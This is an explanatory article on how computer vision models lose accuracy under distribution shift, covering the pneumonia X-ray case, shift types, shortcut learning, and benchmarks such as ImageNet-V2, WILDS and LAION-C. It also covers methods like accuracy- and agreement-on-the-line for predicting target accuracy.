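# Predicting and diagnosing performance loss in computer vision models under distribution shift

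## What is distribution shift, and why does it lower a vision model's accuracy?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. In computer vision, the data are images with labels, such as a chest X-ray with its diagnosis or a forest-camera photograph with the species in it. A team usually trains the model on most of its collection and reports the accuracy on the part it held back. That accuracy is a fair forecast only if later images come from the same places in the same proportions. Often they don't. A new hospital, for example, has different scanners and patients. Below, "source" means the setting for which the team built the model, and "target" means the new setting in which people use it.

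### A pneumonia detector at a third hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, and tested it on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training systems and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

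Much of the model's AUC of 0.931 came from telling Mount Sinai X-rays from NIH ones. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A ranking that ignores the images and puts every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore reaches an AUC of 0.861. The model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The Indiana result is close to these single-hospital scores, so the drop from 0.931 doesn't show that Indiana's X-rays were harder. Networks can easily learn to tell the two hospitals apart. One that Zech and colleagues trained for the purpose identified the correct hospital system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two.

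They then tested this explanation directly with five training sets of the same size and overall pneumonia prevalence (5%), varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With 5% prevalence at both, the model scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Across the five sets, a higher score on the training hospitals always went with a lower score in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Also, models trained at only one hospital had no statistically significant loss in Indiana.

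### Three ways for the data to change

Write X for an image and Y for its right label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every pairing of the two, and there is no shift when it is the same in source and target. It factorises in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The joint distribution of images X and labels Y can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y). In the first form, covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed, so the mix of images changes but each image keeps its correct label. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) because the rule for labelling has changed. In the second form, label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed, so some classes become more or less frequent but each class looks the same as before.

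The X-ray study contains all of these shifts. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's all came from outpatients (covariate shift). The Mount Sinai labels came from software that marked an X-ray positive when the radiologist's report explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. This rule was looser than the one at the other two sites (concept shift), so when the two rules label an image differently, no prediction can be correct under both.

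Label shift caused the most visible drop in performance. Zech and colleagues set the Mount Sinai model's threshold so that it caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 48% of the X-rays it flagged showed pneumonia, but in Indiana, where the prevalence was 1.0%, only 1.1% did. Even if the model had correctly cleared the same share of healthy patients in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced that figure to below 2%.

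The two factorisations interact. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's prevalence and a 9% chance at Indiana's. Label shift thus changes P(Y|X) for ambiguous images even though the labelling rule is the same, so it makes sense to reserve "concept shift" for changes in the rule itself. Usage varies, however, and Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, also count the arrival of new classes as concept shift, such as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox.

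### Scanners, subgroups and shortcuts

Practitioners more often describe a shift by its origin. Acquisition shift is a change in how people make the images, such as a different scanner, camera, stain or lighting. In pathology, where doctors examine stained slices of tissue, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol as sources of difference between medical centres. In the sample images of *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from one hospital is markedly more purple than the same kind of tissue from another. The colour doesn't affect whether the tissue contains a tumour, so this is normally a covariate shift. But hospitals may also label images differently, and *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) notes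 that for a widely used set of tumour images, nobody knows in advance whether the labelling varies between hospitals.

A covariate shift can lower accuracy even though every image keeps its correct label, because the model only approximates P(Y|X). The approximation is worse for kinds of images that were scarce in training, so accuracy falls when the shift makes those images more common.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, make this precise. They treat a dataset as a weighted mixture of domains, such as hospitals or cameras, each with a fixed distribution of its own. In subpopulation shift the domains stay the same and only their weights move. Take a model that is right on 95% of the images from scanner A and on 75% of those from scanner B. During testing, nine images in ten come from A:

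0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%

Later the hospital uses both scanners equally:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85%

Accuracy has fallen by eight points, although the labelling rule, the model and its accuracy on each scanner are unchanged. The loss equals the change in the scanner mix (40 points) times the difference in accuracy between the scanners (20 points). The model was also less accurate on scanner B during testing, but B supplied too few images to lower the average much. If images arrive from a third scanner that was absent from the test data, the loss can't be calculated this way because nobody has measured the model's accuracy on that scanner. Koh and colleagues call this harder case domain generalization.

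A shortcut is a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. In the X-ray study, one shortcut was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, which differs between sites. Another arose within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, where the emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the wards did, and the archive stored their images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so the colour scheme was correlated with the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

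Camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed in the wild, each photograph the same background repeatedly, so a model can learn to associate a species with that background. Testing the model on held-out images from the same cameras then greatly overstates its accuracy at new locations, as *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) recounts from earlier work by Beery, Van Horn and Perona.

Some shortcuts still work when a model is used at a new hospital. Chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs, so they appear in many X-rays of the condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that relies on the tube could score well at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency room patients.

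### Why a model can be confidently wrong

An image classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the highest score is its confidence. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. A team can check and adjust calibration on source images, but this doesn't guarantee that confidence will match accuracy on images from a different distribution.

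Suppose the model in the scanner example assigns 93% confidence to its prediction on every image. That matches its accuracy in the old mix, but in the new mix its accuracy is only 85%. Shortcuts make this overconfidence worse because confidence reflects how clearly the model detects the features it relies on. A metal token or a familiar tree stump is easy to detect, so the model can be highly confident even when the image has a different label from the one it associates with that feature.

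The error can also go in the opposite direction. Zech and colleagues plotted the observed frequency of pneumonia against the predicted probability, where a slope of 1 means that the two rise at the same rate. The model trained at Mount Sinai had a slope of 0.047 on NIH images, so patients with much higher predicted risk were hardly more likely to have the disease. The NIH model had a slope of 10.4 at Mount Sinai, so actual risk rose much faster than predicted risk. The AUC would not have revealed either problem, because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

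### The standard test collections

Researchers measure these losses on a few shared datasets. The most familiar is based on ImageNet, a large set of web photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure for collecting and checking photographs. Every model they tried was less accurate on the new test set than on the original, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images.

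Researchers dispute how much harder ImageNet-V2 is than the original. To match the original's difficulty, Recht and colleagues chose photographs that a similar share of crowd workers had accepted as showing the named object. With around ten workers per picture, that share is noisy, and some doubtful pictures get in by luck. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed both sets to 40 new workers per image. The average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku et al. (2024) cite another possible cause, a difference between the two sets in images with several valid labels. Much of the best-known accuracy drop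 in the field may therefore have little to do with the models.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to the original ImageNet photographs, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. For each kind, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. It is 100 for AlexNet by definition and was 76.7 for ResNet-50, a later standard network.

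WILDS instead collects shifts that arise in practice. Camelyon17, one of its ten datasets, contains small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. The model must predict whether a patch contains tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital absent from training. iWildCam, another of the datasets, has 203,029 camera-trap photographs of 182 species, and the test photographs come from cameras not used in training. Models are scored on iWildCam by macro F1, which averages F1 scores over species so that rare species count as much as common ones.

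Koh and colleagues built WILDS from datasets on which distribution shift greatly lowers the performance of standard models. They left out other real shifts, such as driving scenes from new locations, because the losses there were small, so WILDS cannot be used to estimate the typical loss. They also warn that performance can drop because the target images are harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is difficult for any detector, even one trained on images from those regions. Where they had enough data, they therefore trained one model with some images from the target and another without any, then tested both on the same target images. On wheat, the first model scored 63.3% and the second 49.6%, a gap that the difficulty of the images cannot explain.

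### What current models still lose

Models have improved a great deal since these collections appeared. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a seven-billion-parameter image encoder trained without human labels and compares it with strong competing models such as PEcore. For medical images, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reruns the standard Camelyon17 recipe. *OODBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

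| Test and measure | Model | Familiar images | Shifted images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, accuracy | PNASNet, best of its time | 82.9% | 72.2% | Recht and colleagues |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, accuracy | DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | *DINOv3* |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, accuracy | PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | *DINOv3* |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | standard network, 2020 | 93.2% | 70.3% | Koh and colleagues |
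| Camelyon17, accuracy | standard network, 2026 run | 96.6% | 78.7% and 67.3% (two hospitals) | *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | standard network, 2020 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Koh and colleagues |
| Street scenes, accuracy (chance is 50%) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.8% | 86.1% | *OODBench* |

On ordinary photographs the gap has narrowed to about seven points, and the test set may again account for some of that. Elsewhere, progress depends on the kind of shift. A training method in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) raised average accuracy on Camelyon17 from 88.7% to 96.7%, but raised the iWildCam score only from 31.3 to 32.7. This may be because the main difference in Camelyon17 is stain, which varies fairly regularly, while every new camera in iWildCam has its own background, light and animals. Large general-purpose models do not remove the problem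 by themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, scores consistently low on iWildCam until it is trained further on the task.

Pathology now has foundation models, which are large networks that developers pretrain on many slides and others adapt. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve of them with older networks. The foundation models were consistently more robust, but they also lost accuracy when the test slides differed from the training slides. Part of the reason is that they rely on shortcuts. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten models it tested strongly encode the hospital an image came from. When a classifier built on these models predicts the wrong cancer,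 the error tends to come from images of that other cancer from the same hospital.

A robustness index measures whether such a model groups images by biology or by hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of 20 models that scored from 0.463 to 0.877, none of them fully robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning against stain and scanner differences raised the index for every model, towards about 0.9, with little loss in the ability to tell tissue classes apart. However, the index describes a model's internal features, so a hospital would still have to measure accuracy directly.

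### Predicting, noticing and explaining a loss

A team that deploys a model has three tasks, and each needs different data. The first is to predict the loss of accuracy before deployment. In the scanner example, the team can calculate this loss from labelled source images sorted by scanner and a forecast of the new mix of scanners. For a scanner it has never tested, the team needs unlabelled images from the target, or evidence of how similar models performed under similar shifts.

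After release, the team looks for a loss by comparing incoming target images and the model's outputs, usually without labels, with a record from the source. Counting the images from each scanner would show the move from 90/10 to 50/50, but not a drop in accuracy on scanner B from 75% to 60%. To detect that drop, the team needs at least a small sample of labelled target images.

Explaining a loss of accuracy requires the most information. The team needs labelled failures and successes from the target data, comparable source images, and records of scanner, site, date and annotator. It also needs access to the software around the model, because an error such as swapped colour channels can look just like a change of camera.

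## Does accuracy on familiar images predict accuracy on new ones?

Accuracy on familiar images often predicts accuracy on new ones, provided someone has already tested other models on both. Models that do better on familiar images tend to do better on new ones, and for some shifts the relation is regular enough to predict accuracy on new images to within a percentage point or two. For other shifts, the two accuracies are almost unrelated, or models that do better on familiar images do worse on new ones.

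### Accuracy on the line

Older theory gave little reason to expect a consistent relationship between accuracy on familiar images (the source distribution) and accuracy on new ones (the target distribution). It bounds the difference between the two accuracies using a measure of how far apart the distributions are. When they are far apart, the bound allows almost any target accuracy.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each pair of source and target datasets, they trained models on source data, measured their accuracy on the source and target test sets, and plotted each model's two accuracies as a point. The sources included ImageNet, iWildCam, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and FMoW (satellite images, with later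 years as the target).

For many of the shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, 0.997 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version called CIFAR-10.2, and 0.984 for 162 models on FMoW. The fit was looser on iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photographs, with an R² of 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

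Varying a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed its accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, but the two accuracies kept the same linear relationship. This held even for models trained on 1% of CIFAR-10.

### The probit scale

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages can hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues therefore converted both accuracies with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The probit of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1 and that of 97.7% is about 2. The line is then:

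probit(target accuracy) = slope × probit(source accuracy) + intercept

With a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5, a model with 90% source accuracy, which has a probit of 1.28, has a predicted target probit of 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.65, or about 74% accuracy. A model with 95% source accuracy gets about 84% on the target. In this range, a five-point difference on the source therefore corresponds to a difference of nearly ten points on the target.

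Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines arise. Two classes form round clouds of points, and a flat boundary separates them. The probit of a classifier's accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If the shift brings the centres 10% closer together without changing the spread, this ratio falls by 10% for every classifier, which gives a line with slope 0.9. The shift may also push the centres in a random direction, but with many dimensions this hardly matters, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses.

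This model doesn't explain the intercept, since its line passes through zero, but it predicts one kind of failure. Real images vary more in some directions than in others, so noise that is equally strong in all directions changes the shape of the clouds. The accuracies should then no longer fall close to a line. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that varied in the same directions as the images.

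### Effective robustness

A model's effective robustness is its target accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its source accuracy. In the example above, a model with 90% on the source and 79% on the target has an effective robustness of five points. A model with 95% and 84% has none, although it is more accurate on the target. The measure separates gains in target accuracy that come with general accuracy from gains specific to the shift.

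*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fits a line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy across 50 models, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. For PNASNet, which scored 82.9% on ImageNet, the line predicts 72.2% on ImageNet-V2, which matches the measured score. For DINOv3, which scored 88.4% on ImageNet, it predicts 79.4%, and the measured score is 81.4%. DINOv3 therefore gains about nine points over PNASNet on ImageNet-V2. Its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts about seven of those points, and the other two are effective robustness. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different papers.

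DINOv3 learned from images outside ImageNet, and Miller and colleagues found that such pretraining sometimes changes the line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on new ones. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they followed a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with the new camera positions in iWildCam but not with the satellite images in FMoW, which are all taken from above.

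ImageNet networks tested on CIFAR-10 photographs without any training on CIFAR-10 also lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, but less than the linear trend predicts. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself, and part from harder images in the new set.

To fit the line, someone must test several models on labelled target images. A team that has such images can test its own model on them, so the line is most useful when others have published their models' target scores but not the images. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, also notes that this kind of prediction depends on a known line. It plots macro F1 alongside accuracy because shifts often come with class imbalance.

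### Agreement on the line

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without target labels. They used the agreement between two models, which is the share of images on which both predict the same class, right or wrong. They measured it for pairs of neural networks on more than 20 shifts, again on the probit scale. Agreement followed a line only on the shifts where accuracy did, and there the two lines were nearly the same.

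| Shift | Accuracy: slope, intercept (R²) | Agreement: slope, intercept (R²) | Mean error of the estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 (0.999) | 0.857, −0.205 (0.997) | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 (0.999) | 0.839, −0.226 (0.996) | 3.93 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 (0.997) | 0.972, −0.274 (0.993) | 2.06 |
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 (0.998) | 0.954, −0.121 (0.995) | 1.30 |
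| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 (0.738) | 0.411, −0.094 (0.424) | 4.95 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 (0.263) | 0.381, 0.075 (0.226) | 5.47 |

All figures are from Baek and colleagues. The last column is for ALine-D, the better of their two methods.

The simpler method, ALine-S, works as follows. Suppose a team has three networks, A, B and C, labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

1. The team measures how often each pair agrees. A and B agree on 92% of source images and 78% of target images, B and C on 88% and 71%, and A and C on 85% and 67%.
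2. It converts the six rates to probits and fits a line through the three points. The slope is about 0.9 and the intercept about −0.5.
3. It checks that the points lie close to the line. Baek and colleagues treat an R² of at least 0.95 as strong.
4. It measures each network's accuracy on the labelled source images and applies the line. A network with 90% gets an estimate of about 74%, as before.

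A real application needs more than three points for the check to mean much. ALine-S also gives every network with the same source accuracy the same estimate, so it can't show effective robustness. ALine-D can, because it uses each network's own agreement with the others on the target. For every pair it computes:

average target accuracy = target agreement + slope × (average source accuracy − source agreement)

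All quantities are probits. Each pair of networks gives one equation with two unknowns, the networks' target accuracies. Three networks form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. With more than three networks, there are more equations than unknowns, so the method takes the solution that fits them best.

A high R² for agreement doesn't guarantee that the agreement and accuracy lines coincide. On CIFAR-10.2 both fits are almost perfect, but the agreement line is higher. For a network with 90% accuracy on the source data, the agreement line gives 80% and the accuracy line gives 76%. A team without labels would not notice this four-point error.

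The method needs several networks, but they can come from a single training run. Baek and colleagues saved copies of a network every five epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and every epoch on ImageNet. Treating the copies as separate models, they estimated accuracy with a mean error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2. However, the networks must make sufficiently different mistakes. If they all rely on the same hospital marker, they can all give the same wrong answer for a target image. Other kinds of models, such as random forests, often have an agreement line too, but it differs from their accuracy line.

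Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match for neural networks. Models do not seem to need good calibration for their agreement to be informative, since *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that plain agreement ranked models well on two shifts where they were badly calibrated.

### Foundation models

Teams now often start from a large pretrained model and train it only lightly, which makes the resulting models similar to each other. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines whether agreement between such models still predicts their accuracy on new images. One experiment kept CLIP fixed and trained only a final layer, many times. The runs differed in the layer's random starting values, in the order of the training images or in which tenth of the training images they used.

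Only different starting values reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the mean error was 14.6% of the true accuracy with different starting values, compared with 37.0% with different orders and 35.9% with different subsets. With different orders or subsets, the versions agreed on target images almost as often as on source images, which makes the loss of accuracy look too small.

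Even with varied starting values, the estimates were less exact than for networks trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2 their error was 8.4% of the true accuracy, or about six points for a model that scores 70%, compared with 3.0% for a method based on the model's confidence. These figures exclude shifts where agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less, such as iWildCam and Camelyon17.

Mixing several foundation models worked for language tasks, where models pretrained on different texts fell on the same line. Vision models pretrained on different image collections can fall on different lines, so a vision team is safer comparing versions of the same base model. The method also failed for pretrained models used without further training.

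### Shifts without a line

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with a new hospital as the target, is the best-known case where accuracy on familiar images poorly predicts accuracy on new ones. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The spread remained when each model's results were averaged over ten training runs, but strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced it considerably.

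The R² for agreement on Camelyon17 is 0.226, so a team that follows the steps above would at least learn, without labels, that it shouldn't trust the estimate.

In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) tested 44 chest X-ray models, most of them trained on NIH images, on collections from other hospitals. On the probit scale, the correlation between source and target AUC was 0.796, 0.785 and 0.832 for three of the collections. These correspond to R² values of 0.6 to 0.7, far below those for everyday photographs. Models with a higher source AUC still tend to have a higher target AUC, but the linear fit leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

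The choice of accuracy measure also matters. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies shifts in which the label frequencies of the data sources change, much as pneumonia rates differed between the two training hospitals in the X-ray study. It uses worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Across five runs with different random seeds, worst-group accuracy on source data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy on target data, but it did closely follow the size of the shift. Five runs are few, but the result suggests that a linear relationship for average accuracy may not hold for the groups where the model does worst.

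### When the better model does worse

Higher source accuracy can also predict lower target accuracy. Suppose most cows in the source photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, and in the target it is the other way round. A model that relies more on the background will then have higher source accuracy and lower target accuracy.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, compared 1,000 classifiers on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their training seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs, with ten further seeds. For nearly every network, the classifiers with slightly higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The range of source accuracy was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one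 another. These covered a wider range, and their target accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell.

Earlier studies had missed this inverse correlation because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical band because the classifiers had similar source accuracies but widely varying target accuracies. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird.

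They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. When the shift is small, target accuracy rises with source accuracy. When it is larger, more of the features that helped on the source become misleading, so target accuracy may show no clear relationship with source accuracy or may fall as it rises. When the shift is extreme, no model does well on the target. They call this ordering informal and say that it is difficult to estimate how common inverse correlations are. The trade-off is not inevitable, since methods that use more knowledge of the task have exceeded both the best source accuracy and the best target accuracy of their models on Camelyon17.

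### Noisy labels and the wrong line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one set of conditions under which models with higher accuracy on familiar images can have lower accuracy on new ones. The training data contain wrong labels and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, and the model trains until it reproduces every label, including the wrong ones.

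A wrong label contradicts the features that determine the class, so the model can reproduce it only by giving weight to nuisance features. This may do little harm on source images. It does more harm on target images only if the shift changes these features in a direction that, given their weights, favors the wrong class, and if many images lie close enough to the decision boundary for the combined effect to change their predicted class.

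For example, suppose a model classifies an image correctly, with a score 2 above the decision boundary. The model uses 100 nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.05, and the shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the prediction flips. With 20 such features, the score would fall by 0.5 and the prediction would stay correct.

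When some training labels are wrong, more data can lower accuracy on new images. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger training set contains more of them, and the model needs more nuisance features to memorise them. In simulations with label noise, larger training sets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues also tested the idea on images of coloured handwritten digits, where colour was a shortcut. Source and target accuracy rose together when there was little label noise and moved in opposite directions when there was a lot. For satellite images, they made the region a shortcut, corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted every noisy label, source and target accuracy were inversely correlated. The correlation was positive without noise, and positive but weaker when training stopped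 before the model had memorised the noise.

Shortcuts without label noise were not enough to reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones in these experiments. That does not contradict Teney and colleagues, who added no label noise, because their datasets had other shifts and may already contain some wrong labels. The noise rate in the satellite experiment was also very high, so a team with a few per cent of wrong labels may not see the same effect.

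### One model and no target data

With a single model and no images from the new setting, a team can't fit either line. It could borrow one from a published shift, but the prediction depends heavily on which shift it chooses. A source accuracy of 90% corresponds to 82% on the ImageNet-V2 line and 76% on the CIFAR-10.2 line, even though both datasets were attempts to repeat the original collection. On a shift like Camelyon17, a borrowed line would be meaningless. The team can reasonably expect some loss, but it has no sound basis for estimating how much.

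Mahbub and Biswas propose a score that needs only source images. For chest X-rays, they compare a model's outputs on consecutive images of the same patient with its outputs on images of different patients:

score = 1 − (average squared difference, same patient) / (average squared difference, different patients)

A model whose outputs depend mainly on positioning or exposure will have a low score, because its outputs change between two images of the same person. Across the 44 models, the rank correlation between this score and target AUC was 0.84 to 0.86 on three collections. On a fourth, which covers only pneumonia, it was 0.31, or 0.66 when the score was computed for pneumonia alone. Part of the correlation may come from a difference between two groups, since fully trained models all scored higher than those with a frozen base. On the first three collections, the score predicted target AUC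 no better than ordinary source AUC did. The score can help a team choose among candidate models, but it doesn't estimate a single model's accuracy.

If the team has several candidate models, a clearly higher source accuracy is a good reason to prefer one when the new images resemble the old. A difference of a fraction of a percentage point is a poor reason, especially if the labels are noisy or the model may use shortcuts. The team should also keep versions from different stages of training, which cost little to store. Once the first unlabelled target images arrive, the team can measure how often these versions make the same predictions and check whether their agreement on source and target images follows a linear trend that could be used to estimate target accuracy.

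## Which failures can be found before deployment?

A team without any images from the target can still make test images by damaging existing photographs, editing them with an image generator, or rendering scenes from 3D models. It can also check whether attributes recorded in its training data, such as camera and site, are associated with the label. These methods can find specific weaknesses in a model, but they are much worse at predicting how much accuracy it will lose in use, because the loss also depends on how often target images trigger each weakness.

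### Corruption tests

A corruption test applies known kinds of damage, at increasing strengths, to labelled source images. The labels stay the same, so the team can calculate accuracy for each kind and strength without new annotation. A model may tolerate heavy JPEG compression but fail under slight blur. Later tests followed the design of ImageNet-C, which was published in 2019. Most models at that time had been trained only on ImageNet's original photographs, so their training data did not include the damage being tested.

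The corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on images from the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that images with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression are easy to find in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the model was trained on similar corruptions.

LAION-C replaces the old corruptions with six that are unlikely to occur on the web. For example, "mosaic" rebuilds a photograph from small pictures of similar colour, and "stickers" covers the photograph with patches of other images. Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as bird and boat, and tested 58 models. Accuracy varied widely between models, but it had levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C.

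A model may score poorly on distorted images because the distortion erased the object, which would make the test unfair. To check for this, Li and colleagues took a large network pretrained on web images and trained it further on photographs with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
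| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| No distortion | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Training a network on LAION-C raised its average accuracy on the six distortions from 57% to 88%, so the images clearly retain enough information to classify most of them. Li and colleagues think accuracy rose probably because the network learned cues that people would not use. A published test can easily lose its value this way, and they advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis.

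The LAION-C study also showed distorted images to 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, although people did better than every model on images with the strongest vertical-line distortion. A model that fails on LAION-C may therefore be failing at something people also find hard.

The accuracy figures depend on how strong the researchers made each distortion. They set the highest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance. The 57% average therefore cannot be used to predict accuracy at a particular hospital or camera site.

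A model can also become less reliable without losing accuracy. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about images with 19 kinds of corruption. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' probabilities less reliable. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 90% on a clean image and 40% on a slightly blurred one, with the other options at 30% or less. Its accuracy is unchanged, but a little more blur could change the answer. A team should therefore record the probabilities as well as the answers.

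Sui and colleagues kept 849 questions from a pool of 4,000, partly because corruption changed three small models' answers to them. This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but corruption affects these questions more than average, so the results would overstate the performance loss on ordinary questions.

### Rendered scenes

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) uses 3D graphics to test changes that damaging a photograph can't produce, such as showing the same object from behind or in another room. A user supplies 3D models of objects and a set of backgrounds, then chooses what to vary, such as pose, lighting, distance or texture. The software renders the scenes, runs the classifier on them and records its predictions for each setting. The labels are known in advance because the user chose the objects.

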